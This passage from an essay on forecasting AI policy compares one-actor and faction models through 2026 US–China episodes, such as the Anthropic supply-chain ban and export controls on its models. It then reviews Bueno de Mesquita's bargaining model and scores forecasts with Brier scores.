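This map shows where a promise could be held up. If the two governments agreed to exchange test results, the officials who signed would have to persuade somebody else to do the testing. The map doesn't identify factions, because it doesn't show what any of these bodies wants.

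### Why Chinese diplomats can't commit the rest of the government

Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg gave the standard account of this problem in *Policy Making in China* (1988), a study of large energy projects such as the Three Gorges dam. Authority below the top leaders was split among ministries and provinces, many of which had the same rank, and in the Chinese system a body can't give binding orders to another of equal rank. A ministry that wanted a dam had to bargain with everyone whose money, land or permission it needed, or persuade a top leader to step in. Scholars call this arrangement fragmented authoritarianism because voters can't remove the leaders, but the leaders can't personally settle every dispute beneath them.

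China's foreign ministry represents the country in international talks on AI, but according to Asia Society it lacks the technical knowledge, rank and budget to direct the planning commission, the internet regulator, the police or the army. Suppose its diplomats agreed with a rival power that each would warn the other when a new model showed dangerous hacking skills. The internet regulator would have to get the test results from companies, an institute would have to check them, and the state security ministry would have to accept that the rival would see them. Any of these bodies could stop the arrangement by replying slowly, and the diplomats could do little except appeal to more senior officials. Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff, who ranks above the internet regulator, may therefore affect the outcome more than any of the negotiators.

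This theory is based on economic projects of the 1980s, in which ministries had things to trade, and it may fit security questions less well. Xi has also concentrated far more power in his own hands than the leaders of that period had. Asia Society contends that he has nevertheless increased the fragmentation since 2022 by balancing portfolios among senior officials and leaving nobody but himself in charge of AI as a whole. That is plausible, and it would make Xi's promises more reliable and a ministry's less so.

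The evidence on Chinese factions is much thinner than the evidence on American ones. Outsiders can list each official's portfolio and guess at connections, but they rarely learn who argued for what, because Chinese officials don't complain to reporters about their colleagues. Outsiders therefore have no basis for giving the planning commission, for example, a position of 4 and a salience of 0.6 on AI testing. A forecaster will probably do better to model the Chinese leadership as one actor when estimating whether it will agree, and then to lower the chance that the agreement is carried out if several ministries have to cooperate. Washington may also look more divided than Beijing partly because American officials talk more to reporters.

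### A banned supplier and a useful model

In January 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded that every AI contract with his department allow any lawful use. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In late February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. On 3 March Hegseth formally barred them from his department's supply chain as a security risk, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

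On 19 April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most powerful model. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had just banned the company. If the report is right, one part of the Pentagon was using a product that the department's lawyers were describing in court as a danger to national security.

The report has never been officially confirmed. Axios relied on two unnamed sources, the Pentagon and Anthropic declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond. Reuters could not verify the report (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026). The headline of Security Boulevard's *NSA confirms use of Anthropic's Mythos despite Pentagon blacklist* (2026) overstates the evidence, because the article cites the same two sources. The article adds that Trump's order gave agencies six months to phase out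 systems they had already integrated. The NSA may therefore have been within the rules, although it isn't clear that the allowance covered a model as new as Mythos.

A faction model explains the episode easily. Hegseth wanted to punish a supplier that had refused his terms, and the NSA wanted the best available tool for finding security holes. A one-actor model can also explain it, if the government wanted both the tool and a way to pressure its maker. On 17 April, Amodei met Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Axios's sources expected the next steps to concern how departments other than the Pentagon would use Mythos. The meeting alone doesn't show whether one government was keeping its options open or two camps were pursuing different policies.

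The ban itself lasted, although a California court struck down one version of it on 27 August. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the judge found unconstitutional retaliation against Anthropic for speaking out. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other version by two votes to one, under a broader statute that didn't require hostile intent. Anthropic is contesting that ruling. A forecaster who simply assumed that Hegseth would not back down would have predicted the policy well. The NSA report instead bears on whether everyone under him would follow it. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* gives 30 September as the department's deadline for ending all dealings with the company. If the NSA kept using Mythos after that, a slow phase-out would no longer explain it.

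### Four days at the testing centre

Also in April, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI. Asia Society says the White House pushed him out four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* summarises a Washington Post report that the White House removed him once it realised where he had worked.

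The Commerce Department's account differs. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), sources say Burns was still being onboarded when the department chose Chris Fall instead, and an official thanks Burns and mentions a change of direction. The two accounts disagree about who made the decision and whether Burns had really started.

If the Post is right, the case mainly supports Krasner's view of earlier presidents, that the White House controls who runs the departments. Commerce made a choice the White House disliked, and the White House overruled it within a week. Commerce may not have wanted anything different from the White House. Perhaps nobody had checked, in which case the problem was poor coordination. Removing a former Anthropic employee is also consistent with the friendly meeting with Amodei that month, because a unified government might want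 to do business with a company and still not want its former staff judging its models.

The episode is more relevant to whether the government can do what it promises. According to Asia Society, officials reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations while the new executive order took effect. Fall resigned in July after about three months, and the head of CAISI's parent agency became acting director. A forecaster who understood Trump's aims perfectly in May could still have been far too confident that CAISI would publish tests of the leading models over the summer.

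### Ten days after an order against licensing

Trump was due to sign an earlier draft of the June executive order on 21 May, but rejected it hours beforehand. According to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had lobbied against it overnight, and Sacks reportedly dismissed it as something that "doomers" wanted. Trump said he didn't want anything getting in the way of the American lead over China.

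Some of Trump's officials had wanted much more than the draft contained, and had publicly compared their plans to the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve medicines before companies can sell them. Yet both the May draft and the version he signed twelve days later ruled out compulsory licensing of AI models. The lobbying delayed the order by less than two weeks, and its main effect on the text was to cut the maximum length of the voluntary pre-release review from 90 days to 30. Trump's own opposition to binding rules had already decided the larger question of whether to require licences, and a one-actor model of the president would have predicted that outcome.

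The same model would have given a poor forecast ten days later. The administration had just disclaimed any power to license new AI models, but on 12 June it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for everyone to comply.

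The order took an unusual path through the government. On 11 June Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, called Bessent to warn that users could bypass the models' safeguards, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Bessent didn't oversee AI testing, but he had been dealing with Mythos because large American banks planned to use it. The next day the Commerce Department imposed export controls in a letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take the models down.

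Anthropic maintains that the government explicitly approved the release and spent weeks beforehand testing the safeguards with the company. It also says that officials gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that other companies' models could do the same things. Officials replied that Anthropic had ignored a serious problem and failed to "honor" the executive order, even though the scheme was voluntary. They had threatened export controls about two weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos.

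That earlier threat makes the shutdown less of a reversal than it first appears. The order's promise not to license models covered only one section of the order, and export controls rest on separate laws. A government that cares above all about staying ahead of China might leave its companies alone until it suspects that China could get hold of something dangerous. But this can't explain why one part of the government apparently approved the release and another stopped it within a day of a telephone call. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Bessent was also in a dispute with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross wasn't moving urgently enough. The White House denied any rift.

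A faction model wouldn't have predicted the shutdown either, but it could have led a forecaster to notice how many departments had the power to act alone. Any veto player can block a treaty, whereas a single secretary may be able to impose an emergency restriction by letter. Suppose three departments could each restrict an AI model on their own, and each independently had a 1% chance of doing so in any month. The chance that at least one would do so within a year is 1 − 0.99³⁶, or about 30%, while a forecaster who relied on the president's dislike of regulation would probably have said 5%.

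### From Geneva to the September summit

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, so people who test AI systems led neither. That November, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks begun in Geneva did not continue after the United States changed presidents.

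Asia Society blames this mainly on staffing, since generalist diplomats without technical knowledge or power over AI had run the talks. But the same thing would have happened if the new president had no interest in his predecessor's project, which is a simpler explanation because it depends on only one person. The Lima statement suggests that promises are easiest to make when they require nothing of government agencies. It did not require any agency in either country to test, share or report anything.

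Trump and Xi revived the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. China listed a new AI dialogue among the formal results of the summit, but the United States issued no matching statement. When the two leaders met again in Washington in September, the White House promised in a fact sheet to hold another session by November and set up a direct channel for reporting serious AI incidents, though it left unclear which incidents would count (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump was still reluctant to add new guardrails because he feared the United States could lose its lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

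On 10 November Bessent set out his hopes for the next summit, in Shenzhen. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them subject to human judgement. His counterpart was Vice Premier He Lifeng, who oversees finance and trade. Both men are senior enough to get a decision from their leaders, which a foreign ministry department usually cannot do, but neither runs the bodies that would exchange the methods. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* reported that by the middle of the month the talks had yet to produce many tangible results.

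### The chip rule

The United States restricts sales of its best AI chips to China, but Chinese companies found ways around the restrictions, such as renting computing power from data centres abroad. Bessent spent months pressing for a rule to close these loopholes, and the secretary of state and the trade representative agreed with him. Lutnick, whose department writes the rules, wanted a lighter approach. Other advisers disliked economic conflict with Beijing, and Trump was trying to stay on good terms with Xi. As a result, the administration did not issue the rule.

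The argument became public in November. On the 13th Bessent criticised Commerce on television for failing to blacklist Megaspeed, a company accused of diverting chips made by Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, to China. The Straits Times' *‘Under the bus’* describes how Bessent and Lutnick then spent nearly 20 hours on the president's plane and ignored each other on arrival. That weekend Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over his relationship with a suspected Chinese spy. On Monday the 16th the scandal cut the value of large technology companies by almost $1 trillion. Trump told reporters that day that he had heard two views about China and couldn't call either of them wrong. Commerce issued the rule within hours, just before Trump left for Asia and three days before he was to meet Xi.

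The new rule requires overseas data centres with customers in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba to identify who will use the chips, and adds licensing requirements for sales to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries. A one-actor model of a government determined to beat China would have forecast a rule like this eventually, but not months of delay or a decision on the eve of a friendly summit. The dispute between the two secretaries explains the delay, and the scandal explains why it ended. Even so, Trump could have ended the delay in any earlier week, which is Krasner's point about attention. A model with one actor who wasn't paying attention therefore explains the timing nearly as well as a model with two camps.

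Bessent's position would also have been hard to guess from his job. Finance ministries usually dislike measures that upset markets and trade, and he was responsible for talking to Beijing about AI safety. Lutnick's position on China would have been equally hard to guess from his record in June, when he signed the harshest order any administration had given an American AI lab. One of Axios's sources considered Bessent more reasonable than Hegseth on Anthropic. A forecaster who had sorted the cabinet into hawks and doves that summer would have had people in the wrong camps by November. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, offers a simpler reading, in which Bessent wants to work with China on AI risks without giving up chip limits, and one person, or perhaps a government, could consistently hold both aims.

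Most of what outsiders know about the dispute comes from unnamed officials, and the account in which Bessent fought for months and won is flattering to him. He played down the disagreement after he got the rule. His public attack on Commerce is better evidence than any of the leaks, since he made it on camera and at some risk to his standing with Trump.

### A promise without a text

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced on television that they had agreed on human control of military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the agreement in two ways: that humans should take part in any military decision AI makes, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". The first version would cover a drone choosing its route, while the second might cover only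 the start of a war.

According to the American broadcaster VOA, none of the written statements released after the talks contained the agreement. China's official news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, but its account didn't mention the military. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails" and of moderate regulations for safety, provided they didn't destroy trillions of dollars of value. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had yet explained how the agreement would work. News coverage up to early December appears to mention no further meeting on AI.

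Two leaders can make a promise like this in an afternoon, and a model that treats each country as a single actor is enough to forecast that they might. They give up very little by making it, as long as nobody writes it down. The two militaries would have to keep the promise, and Bessent has no authority over either. Hegseth had announced plans in September for a new command devoted to autonomous warfare. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to decide faster than its enemies, and an officer who wants speed has a reason to read "major" as narrowly as possible.

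A forecaster can't sensibly give a probability that the promise will be kept as it stands, because nobody could tell whether it had been. A better question is whether the two governments will publish an agreed text by the end of June 2027. Suppose there is an 80% chance that both leaders still want one by then. A forecaster who treats each government as one actor might therefore forecast 80%. If the agencies in each country independently have an even chance of agreeing on acceptable wording in time, the forecast falls to 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%. These inputs are guesses, but the forecasts differ because the one-actor forecast leaves out whether the agencies will agree.

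### How much of this the president explains

Trump's own aims predict the direction of American policy fairly well. He wants to win a race with China and dislikes binding rules at home. In 2026 those aims led to a voluntary review scheme, a voluntary accord with the labs, and tighter limits on chips for China. In September the administration was still debating a new regulatory body for AI, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reports that Sacks opposed it. The officials who wanted stronger guardrails had been arguing for months, but knowing who they were would have done very little to improve a forecast of new binding rules.

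Some of the quarrels had no effect on policy. Curi describes a rivalry between Commerce and the White House science office at a technology summit, where the visible result was that one office's guests spoke by video and the other's came in person. An accurate map of the factions that week would not have helped anyone forecast policy.

The president's aims say much less about when something will happen, because he attends to AI only some of the time. Imagine a rule that two departments are fighting over. In an ordinary month, there is a 5% chance that it comes out. In a month when a scandal forces the president to choose, the chance is 70%, and scandals of that size occur in 4% of months. The monthly chance is then

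0.96 × 0.05 + 0.04 × 0.70 = 7.6%

and the chance that the rule comes out within six months is 1 − 0.924⁶, or 38%. Someone who thought only about what the government wanted might have said 80%. The larger gain comes once a scandal breaks, because a forecaster who already knew about the stalled rule could move from 7.6% to 70% for that month, and one who didn't would be reading about the wrong company.

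Factions and missing links matter most after an announcement. The NSA may have kept using a banned product, CAISI lost its leaders and stopped publishing, and by September the White House had finished its framework for reviewing some models before release but hadn't made it public. Only the NSA case looks like one part of the government working against another. The other two could be the result of neglect, turnover or caution, and a forecaster can predict them by asking who has to do the work and whether those people will still be there.

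The people around the president can also change. After the November elections, Trump replaced his chief of staff, Wiles, with Stephen Miller. Wiles had listened to Bessent's worries about Mythos and helped to reopen talks between the White House and Anthropic. Miller made his name on immigration, and little is known about his views on AI testing. For now, his arrival is a reason to widen the range of a forecast about American AI policy without moving its centre.

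## How accurate faction models have been

Once the quarrel between Bessent and Lutnick was public, anyone could use it to explain why the chip rule came out late. Forecasting the delay in the spring would have been much harder. To choose between models, a forecaster needs to know how well they do before the event, and political scientists have seldom checked. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita of New York University wrote in *Decision-Making Models, Rigor and New Puzzles* (2004) that comparisons of models' predictive accuracy were "exceptionally rare" in his field. One of the longest records belongs to his own forecasting model, whose earliest form he published in 1980. (Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, who co-wrote the 2026 model of companies racing to build AI, is a different person.)

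### From ratings to a forecast

The model starts from experts' ratings of each group's position, capability and salience, the same three ratings used in the weighted average for the invented lab. The experts specialise in the country or issue. The model then simulates rounds of bargaining in which groups challenge one another and make concessions. Bueno de Mesquita has not published the computer code, which his former firm owns. *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model* (2011), by the Australian defence researchers Scholz, Calbert and Smith, reconstructs the steps from his articles.

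One of his examples concerns how long European governments should wait before applying emission standards to medium-sized cars. The weight in this table is each government's capability times its salience, added up over the governments that wanted the same delay.

| Delay wanted | Governments | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | Germany, Netherlands, Denmark, Luxembourg | 0.248 |
| 7 years | Greece, Belgium, Ireland | 0.093 |
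| 10 years | Britain, France, Italy | 0.336 |

The weighted average is 7.4 years, and the governments eventually agreed on about 8.8.

The model first calculates the chance that each government would win a contest against another. Suppose Germany, which wants 4 years, challenges Britain, which wants 10. The other governments back whichever position is closer to their own, and those at 7 stay out because they are equally far from both. Germany's chance of winning is therefore 0.248 / (0.248 + 0.336), or 42.5%.

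Each government then decides whether a challenge is worth making. On the model's scale, winning this contest is worth 2 to Germany, losing is worth −2 and leaving things as they are is worth 0. Britain's salience is 0.9, which the model treats as a 90% chance that Britain resists. If Britain doesn't resist, Germany simply gets its way. Germany's expected gain from a challenge is

0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (0.425 × 2 − 0.575 × 2) = −0.07

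so it leaves Britain alone. Germany cares slightly less, with a salience of 0.8, and Britain's expected gain from challenging Germany is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × (0.575 × 2 − 0.425 × 2) = 0.64

so Britain makes the challenge.

If both governments had expected to gain, they would have clashed, with an uncertain result. If both had expected to lose, neither would have moved. Here Britain expects to gain more than Germany expects to lose, so they compromise. Germany concedes the distance between them multiplied by the ratio of the two expectations, which is 6 × 0.07 / 0.64, or about 0.7 years. (Had Germany expected to lose more than Britain expected to gain, it would have given in completely.)

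A government may receive several such demands in one round. It gives in to whoever can best enforce a demand, and if several demands are equally enforceable, it accepts the one that requires the smallest concession. Everyone changes position at once, and the next round begins from the new positions. After each round, the forecast is the position that would beat every other in a weighted vote.

These calculations leave out attitudes to risk and assume that a government keeps its position if nobody challenges it. The full model repeats the calculations after estimating how cautious each government is. The estimate assumes that a cautious government chooses a position that its rivals would gain little by challenging.

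The forecast for the cars from Bueno de Mesquita's model was 8.35 years, or 9.05 if the governments were willing to keep negotiating. Both figures are much closer to the real outcome than the weighted average is. But this is a single example, and he chose it himself.

### The CIA's experience

Stanley Feder, a political analyst at the CIA and the National Intelligence Council for twenty years, described the CIA's use of the model in "Factions and Policon", a classified article that the agency later released. Policon was the original name of Bueno de Mesquita's firm. Feder reportedly used the model more than a thousand times, and he wrote about it again in a 2002 review article. The agency used it to study questions such as whether a wage dispute could bring down the Italian government and how South Korea's government would respond to large demonstrations. A faction model suited these questions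 because the answers depended on divisions inside a country.

According to *Judging Judgment* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010), Feder found that the model and the experts who supplied its ratings both predicted the right direction about 90% of the time. The model was exactly right about 60% of the time, and the experts half as often. In the cases Feder examined where the two disagreed, the model was right.

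The experts matched the 90% figure that people often quote as evidence for the model, but the model's forecasts were more precise. A forecast that "the lab will accept weaker testing than the government wants" may be true but of little use to someone who needs to know whether the agreement will be at 6 or 4. Feder complained, in remarks quoted in *The New Nostradamus*, that the agency's ordinary analyses were vague even when they were right. Some of the model's advantage may therefore come from making people state a number, which they could do without simulating any bargaining.

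The experts also supplied nearly all the information. An analyst who has to rate every group's position, power and interest separately may notice things she would miss if asked only what will happen. Finding out what the simulated challenges add would require comparing the model's forecasts with a weighted average of the same ratings.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his studies of expert political forecasts, raised a similar objection. He called Bueno de Mesquita's record impressive, but pointed out that simply averaging several experts' forecasts often beats individual experts, who are easy to beat. Bueno de Mesquita replied by comparing his newest model with an even simpler method, which was to assume that nothing changes. Using only data from 1980, the model predicted how democratic each of about 100 countries would be in every year up to 2008. It did worse than the no-change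 forecast in the 1980s but better after 1990.

The comparison has two weaknesses as evidence for splitting actors. The model dates from 2009, when its author knew that many countries had become more democratic after the Cold War, although he gave the model no data from those years. The ratings also covered only pressure from other countries, not domestic politics, so the model treated each country as a single actor.

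Outsiders cannot check most of the model's forecasts, and without a full list they cannot count the failures. *The Future as Arbiter of Theoretical Controversies* (Ray and Russett, 1996) notes that Bueno de Mesquita's firm produced most of the forecasts for private clients. The CIA has released some of its questions but not when it asked them.

There are also public forecasts, and Bueno de Mesquita says academic outlets accepted or published hundreds before the outcomes were known. In 1984 he wrote that Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani were the men able to dominate Iranian politics, with Khamenei slightly ahead. Five years later Khamenei became supreme leader and Rafsanjani became president. This is one of the forecasts people remember because they came true, but it is still a success for modelling divisions within a government, because a model that treats Iran as a single actor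 cannot forecast who will run it.

### Can anyone else get the same answers?

Scholz and colleagues reproduced the car example only roughly. They checked three graphs that show which governments expect to gain by challenging which others. On two of them, every government Bueno de Mesquita had labelled fell in the right quarter of the graph. The third was supposed to show the Netherlands' view, but it matched only when they recalculated it for Luxembourg, so they concluded that the published version was a mistake. Their results for an example from a 1997 article were wildly different from his.

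Their forecasts for the cars also kept changing from round to round. The winning delay was 8.4 years after the first round, 9.9 after each of the next four, and then 7.4, 8.8 and 9.6. The seventh-round figure of 8.8 almost exactly matches the real outcome, but only someone who already knew that outcome would have had a reason to stop there. Scholz and colleagues saw no reason in the model's steps to expect the forecasts to settle. They also had to guess how likely an unchallenged government is to stay put, and changing this from 100% to 50% moved Greece and Belgium to different quarters of a graph. They judged it premature to build on the model.

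Part of the instability comes from using the position that wins a weighted vote. Before any bargaining, the winning position in the table above is 7 years. If an expert had rated Britain's salience at 0.95 instead of 0.90, it would jump to 10 years, while the weighted average would rise by only 0.03 years. No expert can reliably tell 0.90 from 0.95, so a forecaster who uses a model like this should change each rating slightly and see whether the answer changes.

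### What the European comparison tested

The most thorough comparison of such models covers lawmaking in the European Union. *The European Union Decides* (Thomson, Stokman, Achen and colleagues, 2006) examines more than 160 disputed issues raised by nearly 70 European Commission proposals. It records what each participant wanted on each issue and tests a range of models against the decisions reached.

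In their chapter of the book, Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén divide the models into two kinds. Procedural models are based on the formal rules, such as who makes the first proposal and who must consent to it. They also require some judgement about informal practice, because scholars disagree even about whether the Council or the Parliament moves first. Bargaining models focus on the informal negotiations before the formal decision.

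Christopher Achen compared the results in his chapter *Evaluating political decision-making models* and found that the bargaining models generally forecast better than the procedural ones. Simple compromise models, which come close to averaging what the participants want, did particularly well. Bueno de Mesquita concedes in *Judging Judgment* that rival models beat his in this comparison, although his had done better in an earlier European test in 1994. In *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (2011), he reports that his newer model beats its competitors in most tests on the European data, but the decisions were already public by then.

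For someone forecasting a safety commitment, this is a good reason to try a weighted average before building anything more elaborate. But procedure probably matters less in the European Union than it would in a lab where one person holds a firm veto, because European governments expect to negotiate again next month and try not to outvote one another. The data also provide little evidence about whether to split an organisation into factions. The participants were mostly whole governments, so the models gave France one position even if its environment and industry ministries wanted different things. The comparison tests only how much detail about bargaining is useful once the actors have been chosen.

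### People playing the parties

Another way to forecast conflicts is to have people act them out. Kesten Green's *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002) tested this on six real disputes, disguised or obscure enough that participants were unlikely to recognise them. One was among British Steel managers with conflicting interests in an investment decision. Game theorists got 37% of their 99 forecasts right, and people using unaided judgement got 28% right. When groups played the parties and negotiated, the result matched the real decision 64% of the time.

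*Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) was a follow-up with eight conflicts, five of them from earlier research. The game theorists were right 31% of the time and the students 32%, while acting out the conflict gave the right answer 62% of the time. Both studies tested what game theorists do when given a practical problem, not Bueno de Mesquita's model.

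These results are encouraging for faction models, because people playing a role have to respond to what the others do. A New Zealand power company had its executives act as rival generating firms before a new market opened. The executives didn't believe the result and ignored it, but a manager later admitted that the exercise had "foretold the future". Still, whoever wrote Green's case descriptions could know how each dispute had ended, which may have influenced the choice of facts. A forecaster who asks colleagues to play a lab's safety and product heads has to write the description without knowing the outcome, and will probably do worse than 64%.

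### Keeping score

None of these tests involved AI companies or safety commitments, and the comparison of ten outcomes at AI labs was made in hindsight. A forecaster of such commitments should therefore score her own predictions. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probabilities she gave and what happened, counting a kept pledge as 1 and a broken one as 0. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

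Suppose labs make five pledges and keep three:

| Pledge | Result | One-actor model | Same forecast for all | Faction model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Kept | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | Kept | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C | Kept | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| D | Broken | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| E | Broken | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Brier score | | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.08 |

For the one-actor model, the calculation is (3 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) / 5 = 0.28. The constant forecast of 0.6 looks better than it should, because nobody knew in advance that labs would keep three of the five pledges. A fairer version would use the share of earlier pledges that labs had kept.

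The faction model seems much more accurate than the one-actor model, but only because of the two broken pledges. On the three kept ones it did slightly worse. Chance could also produce a score this good. If the map of factions were worthless and the five probabilities were assigned at random, there would be ten equally likely ways to choose which three pledges got the highest probabilities. One of those ways picks the three kept pledges and scores 0.08. An analyst who knew the results and tried ten such maps would have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one that fit this well. On average a worthless map scores 0.29, which is worse than the score from giving every pledge a probability of 0.6.

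An analyst can fit a faction map to a known outcome without meaning to mislead anyone. She drops the legal department because it "turned out not to matter" and gives the product team more weight because it clearly did. After a few such corrections the map fits, and she may remember only the last version.

Even honest forecasts take a long time to separate two models. The faction model's advantage in the table varies from pledge to pledge with a standard deviation of about 0.29. If its true advantage were 0.04, which would still be worth having, the number of pledges needed for that advantage to reach twice its standard error would be

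(2 × 0.29 / 0.04)² ≈ 210

In the geopolitical tournament described in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015), 743 participants made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 events over two years. One person following AI labs won't collect 200 results soon, and six companies' promises under the same accord are not six independent tests. She can learn faster by also scoring forecasts of intermediate steps, such as whether the engineers prepare the model on time or whether the company names an auditor by the deadline.

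### Fixing the factions in advance

The simplest way for a forecaster to avoid fitting a faction map to the outcome is to write the map down, with a date, before the outcome is known. She should list each faction's members, position, capability and salience, and record the resulting probability. If she later discovers a faction she missed, she can make a new forecast from that day, but the old one still counts toward her score. She should also keep the maps she rejected, so she knows how many she tried.

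The same note should contain a forecast from the simplest serious alternative to the faction model. For the strictness of a pledge, this might be the chief executive's position or a plain average of what the groups want. For whether a lab keeps its pledge, it might be the one-actor forecast or the share of similar pledges that labs have kept. The forecaster should update both forecasts at the same time, because otherwise the faction model may be more accurate only because it uses newer information.

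She should also name something that would count against the split. It has to be an event that she would expect if the factions were real and would not expect otherwise. Suppose she is 70% confident that the invented lab's product division is a separate faction on testing. If it is, she thinks there is an 80% chance that it will ask for an exemption the first time a test threatens a launch date. If it isn't, the chance is 20%. A test then delays a launch and the division asks for nothing. Her confidence should fall to

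(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 37%

If she hadn't named the event beforehand, she could easily have decided that the division must have complained in private.

Past cases can still be useful for testing a faction model if the person applying it doesn't know how they ended. A colleague could read only the documents that were public the day before a decision, list the factions and estimate the probability of a given outcome. It would be hard to find anyone suitable who doesn't already know about Altman's dismissal, but an obscure pledge to publish a technical report by a certain date would work quite well.
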